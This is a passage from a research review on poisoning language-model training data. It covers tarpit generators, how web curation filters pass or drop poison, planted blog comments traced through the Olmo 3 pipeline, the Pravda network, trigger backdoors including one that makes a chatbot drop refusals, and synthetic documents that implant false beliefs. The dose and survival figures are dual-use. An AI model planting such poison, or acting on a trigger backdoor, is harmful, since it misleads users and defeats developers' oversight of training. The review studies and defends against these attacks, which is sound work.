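The rules can let through most nonsense pages when the layout is right. A blogger's home-made tarpit also used Markov text, yet 69.1 per cent of its archived pages survived FineWeb's pipeline. The researchers rebuilt its page format and filled it with their own nonsense, and 91.9 per cent of those pages survived. When they then changed one feature of the format at a time, including details as small as punctuation, survival fell as low as zero. The DataComp-LM classifier rejected every page in the rebuilt format before these changes. However, the nonsense came from nineteenth-century scientific prose, so the old-fashioned language may partly explain the rejections.

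### Scores from the learned classifiers

When the researchers scored documents directly with the DataComp-LM classifier, without running the earlier steps, 42.6 per cent of Poison Fountain's text scored above the keep threshold. That is nearly four times the rate for real English pages from the raw crawl, which was 11.2 per cent. The figure in the table is only 0.1 per cent because the word rule and other early stages remove most of Poison Fountain's text before the classifier scores it.

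The classifier evidently gives unreliable scores to material unlike its training examples. It passed 89.7 per cent of Iocaine's output, which consists of titles and links. Some of the scores behind the 42.6 per cent figure may be unreliable in the same way, although documentation does have something in common with instruction-style answers. The figure therefore does not show that the classifier finds Poison Fountain's text especially well written.

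The FineWeb-Edu classifier, which scores text from 0 to 5, gave Poison Fountain's text an average of 1.21 and ordinary FineWeb pages 1.14. That 0.07-point difference is much smaller than the 0.3 points that Wikipedia-style rewriting added in Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's experiment. Both averages are far below the usual cut-off of 3, so a developer using that filter would presumably discard most of this text along with most of the web. The study of Poison Fountain gives only the averages, not the share of documents that reach 3.

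Neither classifier gave the text a lower score for its errors, as expected if they measure form rather than truth. But nobody scored a corrected version of the same documents, so the comparison mixes the effect of errors with the effects of subject and genre. Some pipelines also drop text with high perplexity, meaning text that a language model finds hard to predict, but this filter would do no better. Poison Fountain's text had a median perplexity of 31, against 42 for FineWeb pages, so it was more predictable than real web text.

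### Published attacks and their clean counterparts

Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on any of this output, so Poison Fountain's text may have no effect on a model. To test the filters on poison that does work, they took three attacks from earlier research and ran each poisoned document through the filters, along with the clean document it was made from.

- A set of 445 film reviews contains a rare word that makes a sentiment classifier give the wrong verdict. The poisoned and clean versions survived the three web pipelines at identical rates. A separate perplexity filter, which the published pipelines leave out, cost the poisoned reviews 3.4 percentage points.
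- TrojanPuzzle, an attack on code-completion models, comes as 180 pairs. The poisoned versions did between 0 and 3.3 points worse in the pipelines. Each of its three variants has 60 pairs, so 3.3 points could be as few as two documents.
- An attack on preference data, the ratings that developers use in post-training, makes a chatbot drop its refusals when a trigger appears. Across 2,000 pairs the difference ranged from 5.9 points against the poisoned version to 6.4 points in its favour.

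The largest gap in the pipelines or in the full sequence of individual filters was 6.4 points, but a single filter can have a larger one. The rule-based quality check accepted poisoned TrojanPuzzle files 8 to 10 points more often than clean ones, because short files tend to fail and the inserted material made them longer.

These results show that the filters do not react to the presence of a working attack, but not that the attacks would work through the web. The film reviews were for training a small classifier, and the preference attack belongs to post-training. Two documents can also have matching survival rates because the filters usually reject both, so a match doesn't show that the rates are high.

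### What reached Common Crawl and FineWeb

A tool's output can enter a training set only if a crawler stores it. Commercial crawlers do not publish what they store, so the researchers searched Common Crawl. Starting from 173 candidate addresses mentioned on Reddit, they found eight that people had disclosed as serving generated text. They then downloaded every archived page to check its contents.

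| Source | Captures, January to June 2026 | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain's feed | 14 | 14 |
| Nepenthes maze | 511 | 495 |
| The blogger's tarpit | 179 | 55 |
| Five others | 0 | 0 |

The tools' developers run all three sites that have archived captures. The team could identify only one independent deployment of Poison Fountain, and the archive had no record of it. All ten archived Poison Fountain code files passed the StarCoder2 pipeline, and the four text files are too few to give a rate.

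Released training data contains even less. The FineWeb release stops at June 2025, months before Poison Fountain existed, so only the Nepenthes maze could appear in it. The researchers searched two of the crawls behind FineWeb, which contain more than 443 million documents and 36 of the captured maze pages, and found one of those pages in the release. It is nonsense generated by a Markov chain, and the language filter had scored it 0.985 for English. Their reproduced pipeline had predicted about one surviving page in 36, which gives some reason to trust the other survival rates.

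Fourteen documents in six months is a minimum count for Poison Fountain. Websites that forward crawlers to it have no reason to say so, and nobody can find its text by searching for a distinctive error. Every error that the annotators confirmed appeared exactly once in the 2,000 responses, because the service writes something new each time.

The same property probably limits what the service can do to a model. In the experiment where about 250 documents planted a backdoor, all the documents taught one behaviour. Poison Fountain's documents each contain different mistakes, so a model that trained on 250 of them would meet hundreds of unrelated errors, most of them only once. These errors would amount to neither belief manipulation nor a backdoor, though enough of them might lower the model's general accuracy. A pump maker who wants one false claim believed would have to repeat that claim.

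### Wikipedia hoaxes

Quality filters and human readers can make similar mistakes about well-presented text, and Wikipedia has kept unusually good records of the mistakes human readers make. In *Disinformation on the Web*, Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016) studied all 21,218 English Wikipedia articles that an editor had flagged as a hoax and the community had then deleted. These are whole articles about invented people, places or events. The study leaves out false sentences inside otherwise accurate articles, which are harder to find.

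Trusted Wikipedia editors check new articles as they appear, and they flagged 90 per cent of the hoaxes within an hour of that check. But one in a hundred lasted more than a year, and the longer a hoax survives, the more likely it is to keep surviving. A hoax that has survived its first day has an even chance of surviving another month and an 18 per cent chance of surviving another year. An article about an invented war, the "Bicholim conflict", earned Wikipedia's official "good article" status and kept it for about five years until it was exposed in 2012. An Aboriginal god invented in another hoax appeared as real in at least one non-fiction book.

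Long-lived hoaxes matter most for training data, because a copy of Wikipedia made on a given day contains nearly all of the hoaxes that last for years but few of those that editors remove within the hour. The figure of one in a hundred is a minimum, because the study can include only hoaxes that somebody eventually caught.

Kumar and colleagues also showed people pairs of articles, one hoax and one genuine, and asked them to pick the hoax without searching the web or following links. They were right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. An automatic classifier was right 86 per cent of the time on the same pairs. The human raters tended to trust articles with good formatting. The classifier could also use facts from outside the article, such as how often other Wikipedia articles had already mentioned the subject and whether the creator had edited anything before.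 Most genuine articles come from established editors, whereas hoaxes tend to come from accounts registered for the purpose. A quality classifier scores the text alone, so it lacks these outside facts, as the human raters did.

Good form is less typical of hoaxes than this suggests. Kumar and colleagues found that successful hoaxes were nearly twice as long as legitimate articles but had fewer of Wikipedia's usual features, such as summary boxes and links between articles. *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (2023) compared a different set of hoaxes with articles created on the same days and found that most of the hoaxes were similar in length or slightly shorter. They also had fewer links to pages outside Wikipedia, presumably because a hoaxer would have to create those pages too. Extraction normally discards links, so the quality classifier can't use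 this clue. *Hoaxpedia* (2024) provides data for detecting hoaxes from their content. It combines 311 hoax articles with about 30,000 real ones on similar subjects, which makes it harder for a detector to succeed by recognising the topic.

Most of these records predate language models that can write a passable encyclopedia article. With little effort, a model can produce the length, tidy sections and right tone that human raters trusted, though it can't as easily produce an editing history or earlier mentions in other people's articles.

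### Learned in training or fetched by search

When a chatbot repeats a false claim from the web, it may have learned the claim in training or found it by searching the web while answering. Curation filters are relevant only to the first case, because text that a chatbot fetches during a conversation never passes through the pre-training pipeline. Press reports often don't distinguish between the two.

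Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who spent twenty minutes writing a page on his own website that ranked him as the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters, citing a championship that does not exist. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. They must have found the page by searching, not through training as the post's title suggests, because developers take months to collect text, filter it and train a model on it.

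In a similar case from June 2026, AI-generated search results reported that Donald Trump and J.D. Vance had died of rabies (Dellinger, 2026, *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*). Members of a Reddit forum whose purpose is to feed misinformation to AI had been posting about Vance's death. Dellinger attributes the error partly to their campaign and partly to the AI system muddling several sources. The false story reached a search tool, but the incident doesn't show whether any model learned it in training.

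Reports like these also leave out failures. A planted page makes news only when it surfaces in a chatbot's answer, so the reports can't be used to work out a success rate. Showing that a model had learned a claim would require a test with web search switched off, ideally on a model whose training data outsiders can check for the planted text.

### The Pravda network

The most disputed case is the Pravda network, or Portal Kombat, a group of websites that republishes Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources in many languages. (It has no connection with the newspaper *Pravda*.) VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed the network in February 2024. According to the American Sunlight Project, a research group cited in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network published more than 3.6 million articles in one year. Researchers from the group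 coined the term "LLM grooming" for flooding the web with text so that language models will repeat it. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, they describe this as the network's "potential intent".

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported an audit in which it asked ten leading chatbots about false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5 per cent of answers, debunked them in 48.2 per cent and were inconclusive in 18.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

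Accounts of the audit disagree on how the claims reached the chatbots. Meduza (2025), a Russian news outlet in exile, ran a headline about training data but quotes NewsGuard as saying that the network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", which suggests live search. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* states as fact that the content enters the training data of major chatbots. NewsGuard's percentages are based on chatbots' answers, so they can't show whether the claims came from training data or live search.

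Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, offered a different explanation: data voids, which are topics that good sources barely cover, so a search turns up whatever poor material exists. On a single day in April 2025, they gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5 per cent) supported a false claim, and 34 (8 per cent) cited a site in the Pravda network. Most of the answers that cited the network debunked the claim or called it unverified, but about a third of those that didn't support the claim presented the network's sites as one side of "conflicting reports".

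Alyukov and colleagues base their case for data voids on which prompts produced the citations. Five prompts came from NewsGuard's audit, five copied obscure claims that appeared only in the network's stories, and three concerned false claims that reputable outlets had widely debunked. The NewsGuard prompts produced 14 of the 34 citations, the obscure claims produced the other 20, and the widely debunked claims produced none. The researchers argue that citations would have appeared across all kinds of prompts if the network had groomed the chatbots successfully.

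This is good evidence about search but much weaker evidence about training, because a citation shows where a chatbot looked during the conversation, and a model doesn't cite what it learned. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims, by calculation from the published rates, although almost all the citations of Pravda sites came from Copilot. Gemini's errors could come from training, from other websites or from a tendency to go along with the wording of a prompt, and the study was not designed to separate these causes.

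The gap between 33 and 5 per cent is also hard to interpret. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts or coding scheme, for choosing obscure prompts meant to evade safety filters, and for counting claims that chatbots flagged as disinformation together with claims they repeated. The two audits also covered different chatbots and mostly different prompts. In November 2025, a writer at the University of Technology Sydney ran an informal retest and found no Pravda links, but it used only a handful of queries, so it is weak evidence (UTS, 2025).

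Data voids and deliberate flooding can occur together, as Lawfare, a website on law and national security, points out. An invented event starts as a data void because no reputable outlet reports on something that did not happen. Whoever publishes the first thousand articles about it both creates the void and fills it. Alyukov and colleagues concede that some voids may be artificial. Their evidence counts against the network having changed chatbots' answers on well-covered subjects, but leaves open whether it can change them on subjects with no coverage.

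Missing sources could matter in training too. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) examined the crawler rules of 3,668 news outlets. Among outlets that a rating site judged highly factual, 55.4 per cent blocked OpenAI's training crawler, against 3.7 per cent of those it rated low for factual accuracy. A developer that respects these rules starts with a poorer selection of news before any filter runs. The network's text can also reach training data through better sources. EUvsDisinfo, an EU project that tracks Russian disinformation, reports that Wikipedia has quoted some of the network's sites.

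No published study reports what fraction of the network's articles survive a curation pipeline. Deduplication would presumably remove many of them, because the sites republish existing material, but it would not treat translations as copies. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the report on a multilingual European model, describes removing the network's domains from the training data by address, along with other sites under EU sanctions. This works regardless of how well the articles are written. The report justifies the removal by citing NewsGuard's finding that chatbots repeated the network's claims a third of the time, but that figure may reflect live search, which no filter on training data would affect.

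## Planted comments followed through a data pipeline

The tools and news networks described so far publish text on sites their owners control. Someone without a website can also plant text by commenting on other people's articles. Graf and colleagues estimated how often such a comment would end up in a training set. Their method, HalfLife, follows the comment through the published pipeline of *Olmo 3*.

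### From comment box to training set

The estimate multiplies five rates, each of which applies to whatever the step before it let through.

| Step | Share that gets through | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The page takes comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The extractor captures the comment's text | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the language filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
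| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The result is about one page in 750. The paper's introduction gives a slightly higher figure, 0.15 per cent.

For the first rate, Graf and colleagues searched 100 archive files from Common Crawl's December 2025 snapshot. They found comment systems on 372,883 pages, most of them running the blogging software WordPress. Only 84,429 of these pages let a visitor post without an account. The 3.4 per cent rate appears to be based on this smaller group, since 100 such files hold roughly 2.5 million pages. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that it may still be too high, because a site can block automated posting in ways that don't show in the page's HTML. Owners also delete spam.

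The second rate depends on the extraction program. Graf and colleagues posted test comments on their own local copies of WordPress with default settings and confirmed that the comments reached the plain text produced by Resiliparse, the extractor used for Olmo 3. FineWeb uses a different extractor, Trafilatura, whose documentation lists comments as an optional element. A developer who switched that option off would remove most planted comments without examining their text.

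The extractor also affects which pages survive the later filters. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran the same pages through three extractors and then through the DataComp-LM filters. Only 39 per cent of the pages that passed the filters did so with more than one extractor. Resiliparse yielded the most text, 39 billion tokens in the smallest test against 27 billion for Trafilatura. Combining the output of all three raised the yield by up to 71 per cent with no loss on benchmarks, and a pipeline built that way would presumably let in more pages with planted comments. The 0.13 per cent figure comes from one pipeline, and another could give quite a different result.

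The language filter's 40.4 per cent pass rate mostly reflects how much of the crawled web is in English. FineWeb's English check passes about the same share, according to *FineWeb2*. Together, the rule-based and language filters keep 11.6 per cent of pages in the simulation, compared with 15.4 per cent in the real Olmo 3 run. The simulation therefore roughly matches the real run, though it is perhaps a little strict.

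The product includes no separate rate for deduplication, although deduplication removed three quarters of the documents that remained at that stage of the Olmo 3 run. Many of the removed documents were presumably repeat crawls of the same page. When several versions are nearly identical, the Olmo pipeline keeps the most recently crawled one. A version with a new comment would therefore tend to replace the older, clean one, unless a moderator had deleted the comment before the crawler came back.

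The 0.13 per cent figure applies to a page drawn at random from the crawl, but an attacker would not choose pages at random. On a page known to take comments, only the last four rates apply, and they multiply to 3.9 per cent, or about one comment in 25. If the page is also in English, the chance is nearer one in ten, assuming the other rates stay the same. Graf and colleagues conclude that enough pages are open to comments for planted text to exceed known poisoning thresholds.

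Graf and colleagues planted nothing on live websites, to avoid harming them. They also did not check their rates against a released dataset, though Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did so on a tiny scale for tarpit pages. The crawlers that commercial laboratories run may differ from Common Crawl's.

Comments can take this route because they sit in the page as plain text, which most advertisements do not. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in the archived pages and found that 93 per cent were empty placeholders. Advertising networks fill a slot only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl stores pages without running it. They then loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser. Most of the advertisements appeared, but in sealed frames that text extraction cannot read, and none of the readable text came from an advertiser. So the pump maker from the earlier example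 could not get its claims into training data by buying ordinary banner space.

### One score for the page and its comments

The quality filter passed nearly half of the pages that reached it, so disguising the comments perfectly could at most roughly double the total. But the classifier gives a single score to all the text extracted from a page, based on an average over the words, so it never scores the comment by itself. A 40-word comment under a 960-word article makes up 4 per cent of that average, so even a crude or absurd comment will hardly change the score.

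One of the test comments claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia. The page carrying it got a quality score of 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1 and passed easily, because the cut-off for its topic (education and jobs) was about 0.00001. A page with such a low score can pass because the Olmo pipeline uses the scores only to rank pages within a topic, and most web pages presumably score close to zero.

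The three filters kept 7.2 per cent of the comments written by ordinary visitors and 5.5 per cent of the planted ones. Differences between the pages could explain a gap of that size, and the filters have no way to assess what a comment claims. Graf and colleagues also found that repeatedly revising planted comments based on the filters' results did not significantly raise their survival rate, as one would expect if survival depends mostly on the surrounding page.

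A pipeline can filter comments separately from other text. The first version of *Dolma* dropped every Reddit comment with fewer than 500 characters or fewer than three votes. A planted comment of two or three sentences would usually be too short, and a longer one would need votes from other users. Graf and colleagues suggest either removing comments from ordinary web pages or filtering them separately.

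Planted comments thus pass the quality filter without any evasion technique, because the score depends mostly on the article above them. A clumsy comment would probably do about as well as a polished one.

### What rewriting removes

The wording of poisoned text matters much more when a developer rewrites web text before training. Graf and colleagues inserted each of the four attacks from the earlier study by Zhang, Rando and colleagues into 250 to 310 documents that had already passed the filters. They then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, paraphrase the documents paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

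| Planted text | What had to survive | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | Trigger and random characters | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word after a trigger | The repetition | 1.0% |
| An unsafe answer after a trigger | The trigger string | 6.7% |
| A claim that one product or company is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

The unsafe answers survived in 70.0 per cent of documents. Paraphrasing kept the harmful content but removed the odd string meant to trigger it, so most of these documents could no longer teach the backdoor. Other trigger strings survived no more often.

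The claims survived because a paraphrase is meant to keep the meaning of a passage, but only 34.3 per cent of the documents kept the claim in its original question-and-answer form. That form may matter to the attack, since Zhang, Rando and colleagues wrote their poison as chats to make its effects last through post-training. Graf and colleagues trained their models on the original claims, not on paraphrases, so it is unknown how strongly a paraphrased claim would still influence a model. The survival rates also come from one model rewriting in one style, and a second language model judged whether each claim was still there.

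*Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes rewriting as a defence against poisoned fine-tuning data, the smaller datasets that developers use to adapt a finished model. To test how rewriting affects harmless data, the researchers fine-tuned four models on a well-known set of instructions and answers and on four rewritten versions of it. Benchmark scores generally held up or improved. One model gained 8.1 points on a test of following instructions, though two of the rewriting methods lowered a smaller model's average. The paper concludes that rewriting can preserve the semantic content a model needs. A false claim is also semantic content, so rewriting may preserve it too. Going by the figures from Graf and colleagues, this defence should work well against odd strings and much less well against a plainly worded falsehood.

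### Training runs with planted preferences

To measure the effect of planted text, Graf and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The poison praised Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna. The researchers wrote 20 short pieces for each pair and formatted each piece in three ways, as a chat with user and assistant labels, as a labelled question and answer, and as the same exchange without labels. Poison made up 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 per cent of the training tokens.

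The researchers then recorded how often each model preferred the favoured name. A clean model does so a little over half the time. They measured this again after instruction tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from example conversations. The figures below are for the 0.1 per cent rate, in percentage points above a clean model of the same size.

| Parameters | Before tuning, chat labels | After tuning, chat labels | After tuning, question and answer labels | After tuning, no labels |
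|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 | +8.1 | +9.0 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | +4.6 | +7.7 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | +4.2 | +2.0 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | +2.8 | +0.1 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | +2.2 | −0.3 |

Before tuning, the poison shifted models of every size, and the format made little difference. The largest model shifted by 19.0 points with chat labels and by 18.2 without any. Tuning removed most of the shift, especially in the larger models. The smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the chat format's effect, while the two largest kept less than 15 per cent. In the largest model, the unlabelled format, which was the closest of the three to ordinary prose, had no effect after tuning.

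The gap between +2.6 and −0.3 is probably not meaningful. After tuning, the largest model shifted by 2.3 points at the lowest dose of the chat format, 3.3 at the middle dose and 2.6 at the highest, which was a hundred times the lowest. That looks more like noise around a small effect than a response to the dose, and each figure averages only three pairs of names. Moreover, in the two smallest models, the unlabelled format left the largest effect of the three formats.

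The researchers' questioning method may also have favoured the labelled formats. Before tuning, they questioned each model in the same format as its poison. After tuning, they questioned every model as a chatbot, and the chat-style poison is closer to a chatbot conversation than the unlabelled text is.

Even the unlabelled format differs noticeably from natural writing, since it is a question followed by a short reply that praises the favoured name in nearly every sentence. None of the three formats resembles a blog comment in a visitor's own voice or a well-made article, so the −0.3 is weak evidence of how either would fare.

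Zhang, Rando and colleagues got a more worrying result with models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. At the same 0.1 per cent rate, their planted beliefs still had a measurable effect after instruction tuning and a further stage of training on preferred answers. That makes it risky to conclude from the smaller runs that the effects of this kind of poison disappear in big models. Their study also differed in ways that could matter, since they planted preferences about 100 pairs of products and facts, wrote the chats in the formats of five existing models and used their own choice of tuning data. A measurable effect can also be small, so the two studies' results may be closer than they look.

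Before tuning, model size mattered most at the lowest dose, 0.001 per cent, where the smallest model shifted by 3.0 points and the largest by 11.2. Larger models usually train on more text, so the same share would have meant more poisoned passages. If that was true here, the result suggests that the number of passages matters as well as their share.

### Natural prose as the greater danger

In the rewriting test, plainly worded claims survived more than fifty times as often as random characters. As Graf and colleagues point out, a simple search can also find and remove text with chat labels. The same search would miss text without them. Judging by the evidence about what gets into the data, natural prose is the more dangerous kind of poison.

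After full post-training, however, some of the models that Zhang, Rando and colleagues had poisoned with random characters answered up to 100 per cent of prompts containing the trigger with gibberish. The attack still worked when poison made up only 0.001 per cent of the data. No effect in Graf and colleagues' runs was nearly as strong after tuning.

If the developer rewrites the text, rewriting removes nearly all of the random-character poison but leaves most of the planted claims, so natural prose is the larger remaining problem, though possibly a weak one. Without rewriting, these experiments give no reason to rank natural prose above random characters. Natural prose also has a much larger effect for anyone who directly uses a base model (one that has had no post-training). The unlabelled poison shifted the largest base model by 18 points.

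The doses in the training runs would be hard to reach with comments. The final Olmo 3 mix holds 5.93 trillion tokens, so a dose of 0.1 per cent is about 6 billion tokens, or roughly 120 million comments if a comment averages 50 tokens. Even the lowest dose, 0.001 per cent, would take about 1.2 million comments in the finished data. If one comment in 25 survived the pipeline, an attacker would have to post some 30 million to reach that dose, enough to put one on more than a third of the pages open to them in an average Common Crawl snapshot. (This ignores the extra copies that the Olmo team made of the best-scoring pages.) Spam filters and site owners would probably notice a campaign on that scale.

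Far fewer comments would be needed if the number of poisoned documents matters rather than their share of the data. A few thousand would supply the 250 or so documents that were enough in the widely cited backdoor experiment. But that experiment planted a backdoor rather than changing a model's preference, and Graf and colleagues, who varied the share of poison in the data, didn't test whether a few hundred copies of a claim can change a preference.

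## Training experiments with false claims in good prose

Graf and colleagues planted short replies praising one brand over another in their training data. Other researchers have trained models on false claims in text ranging from one-sentence answers to full imitation news stories and textbook passages. Some put the false text into pre-training data, and others trained a finished chatbot further on false documents. Both methods changed the models' answers, but the size of the change depended heavily on the claim.

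### Small doses in pre-training

Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted preferences about 50 pairs of rival products and false answers to 50 factual comparisons, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest and that Europe is larger than Africa. They picked the favoured product in each pair at random. GPT-4o wrote 50 questions about each pair, with an answer for either side. The researchers put 40 of each pair's questions into the pre-training data with the planted answer and kept the other 10 for testing.

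The test compared the probabilities each model assigned to two prepared answers and counted a success when the planted answer was more probable. The bias persisted after post-training for both products and facts. One 7-billion-parameter model answered that Texas is slightly smaller than California and gave invented areas for both states.

The test questions were new but concerned the same pairs as the poisoned text. The experiment therefore shows that a model will repeat a planted ranking when the wording changes, but not whether it would also get Everest's height wrong. Comparing two prepared sentences can detect small shifts that would rarely change a freely written answer. The models also trained on about 5 per cent of the data used in a full run of the same design, so they had presumably trained on fewer true statements about mountains than a commercial model would.

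The poison made up 0.1 per cent of 100 billion tokens, which is 100 million tokens, or about a million for each pair. With only forty short exchanges per pair, each exchange must have appeared several hundred times, spread over five chat formats. Zhang, Rando and colleagues argue that this kind of poison would probably get past most filters, because it is written in English and has none of the leftover web code that filters look for. They did not test this or account for the repetition. Removing exact copies would leave only a handful of each exchange, and a rule on length might remove those as well. Their argument applies better to the pump maker's buying guide than to the text they used.

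Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, used a proportion of false text a hundred times smaller. They had a language model write false medical information and used it to replace 0.001 per cent of the tokens in a popular public training dataset. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses of language models, reports that harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8 per cent as a result, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. The rise is modest, but a developer who relied on those benchmarks would have seen no reason to withhold the model.

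It is less certain whether the effect outlasts later training. AMPLYFI's *Data poisoning the silent threat to medical market intelligence and LLMs*, a vendor's blog post about the study, lists supervised fine-tuning, careful prompting and letting the model consult outside documents among the measures that fail to prevent the misinformation, but it gives no figures for the fine-tuned models. Babatunde Carew, a physician who reviewed the study for other doctors, considers its use of a single training dataset a significant limitation.

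### Checking medical answers against a knowledge graph

Alber, Yang and colleagues also proposed a defence. Their program checks the medical claims in a model's answer against a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relationships between them, such as which drugs treat which diseases. It treats any claim without a match there as suspect. Unlike a quality classifier, it checks what a passage claims regardless of how well the passage reads.

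According to the clinical review, the check caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful passages and had an F1 score of 85.7 per cent, which implies that about one in five of the passages it flagged was harmless. That error rate might be acceptable for checking a model's answers to medical questions.

False alarms would be a much bigger problem when filtering training data, where misinformation is rare. If half of the passages in the test were misinformation, the published figures would mean that the check wrongly flagged about 23 per cent of sound passages. At that rate, if one medical web page in a thousand were false, more than 99 per cent of the flagged pages would be sound. A developer could still tolerate discarding the flagged pages in a single field, but would lose nearly a quarter of its good medical text.

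The check also depends on a database that specialists have already built. Medicine has unusually good ones, but no comparable database covers garden pumps or the founding dates of small towns. The program also could not distinguish between an invented finding and a true one from last month.

In medical tools that search for documents while answering, hostile instructions hidden in a retrieved page are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data, according to another review, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*.

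### Documents written around a false claim

Some safety researchers deliberately change what models say about the world. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) wanted to replace dangerous knowledge with harmless errors, and to plant false information that would cause a misbehaving model to reveal itself. They had a language model write thousands of documents of many types that all treat a claim as true, then fine-tuned an existing model on them as though they were ordinary pre-training text. Much of this text resembles the well-written poison that a quality filter might pass.

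Anthropic researchers ran most of the tests on Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 40,000 documents for each claim. They repeated the tests on Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o mini and a 70-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek's R1. They chose twelve claims: four false accounts of events after the models' training data ended, four false accounts of earlier events, and four glaring falsehoods, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance (the true law is the square). They count a model as believing a claim if it behaves consistently with the claim in a wide range of contexts, but say it is uncertain whether language models have beliefs in any fuller sense.

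The fine-tuned models answered in line with nearly all the false claims, on both multiple-choice and open-ended questions. In the hardest test, the models saw the true and false accounts side by side and had to say which was more likely. They chose the false account steadily less often as the claims became less plausible. A Haiku model trained on the false cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified the square law as correct when shown both.

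The scores for recent events probably overstate the effect of training. The researchers picked surprising real events, so on one of the tests the models already tended to prefer the false version before fine-tuning. The models also declined to answer about 50 per cent of the open questions on recent events before fine-tuning and about 20 per cent after it, and the researchers left those refusals out.

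Wang and colleagues trained models on incorrect information about hazardous subjects, and the models almost always gave the incorrect version afterwards, even when a user had bypassed their safety training. Their general abilities were unaffected, so, as in the medical study, an ordinary benchmark would not have detected the change.

### Planted claims under challenge

If a model repeats a claim, that is weak evidence that it has absorbed it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested in *Believe It or Not* whether planted claims affect a model's other answers and hold up when someone argues against them. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, using 40,000 synthetic documents for each claim mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

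One of the false claims was that cakes bake best at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. The model fine-tuned on it used the wrong temperature in software for a smart oven, and the error carried over into its answers about kitchen safety and its rough estimates of a bakery's maintenance costs. The model that had learned the cube law changed its estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars.

The researchers then tried to argue the models out of the claims. They told a model that it had just trained on something false and should reason from first principles, asked it to find the mistake in a passage that repeated the claim, and had a second model argue against it for four turns. The models kept asserting most of the claims despite these challenges, and some defended them with details from the synthetic documents. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons at length before answering,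 up to 1,200 tokens of extra reasoning made almost no difference.

They also tested the models with probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) and learn to separate true statements from false ones. An ordinary probe classified most of the planted claims as true and the original facts as false. A stricter probe, trained on a smaller model that held many implanted facts at once, classified most of the planted falsehoods as false.

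| Kind of claim | Example | Under challenge | Strict probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Held | Recognised none as false |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Held | Recognised 2 of 5 |
| Technical error that sounds plausible | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly held | Recognised all |
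| Glaring error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often failed | Recognised all |

The probe's successes do not prove that the model disbelieved those claims. Slocum and colleagues found that their synthetic documents contained far more words of surprise than ordinary web text, and they suspect that the probe was partly detecting this style. Because of the same style, models often revealed a planted claim when asked whether they held any surprising beliefs.

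Other ways of inserting a claim worked less well. When the researchers only put the claim in the instructions that precede a conversation, the model used it in its work but often abandoned it when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tested training on a few hundred documents per claim so that the model would accept a claim when its instructions contained it. This worked better than instructions alone, but the models still gave way when challenged over several turns, and did worse than models fine-tuned on 10,000 documents about a single claim.

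*Believe It or Not* is the most thorough of these studies, though its conclusions depend on how it measures belief. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a post about a small project that repeated some of the earlier Anthropic results, calls measuring belief the core problem in this research, because language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that anyone can look up. For example, whether the cube-law model "believes" the law depends on whether it is asked to solve a physics problem or to find the error.

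A narrower standard is enough for poisoning. A pump maker gains if the model repeats the false claim to customers who ask about pumps, even if the model would drop it after four rounds of argument, because few customers will argue.

### Why some claims take hold

Slocum and colleagues varied the number of documents per claim from 500 to 40,000. The effect usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens, and kept growing for the least plausible claims. The lower end is close to the roughly one million tokens per pair in the pre-training experiment by Zhang, Rando and colleagues. That may be a coincidence, since Zhang and Rando's team repeated a few exchanges in a large body of other text, while Slocum's team trained on thousands of different documents in a short run.

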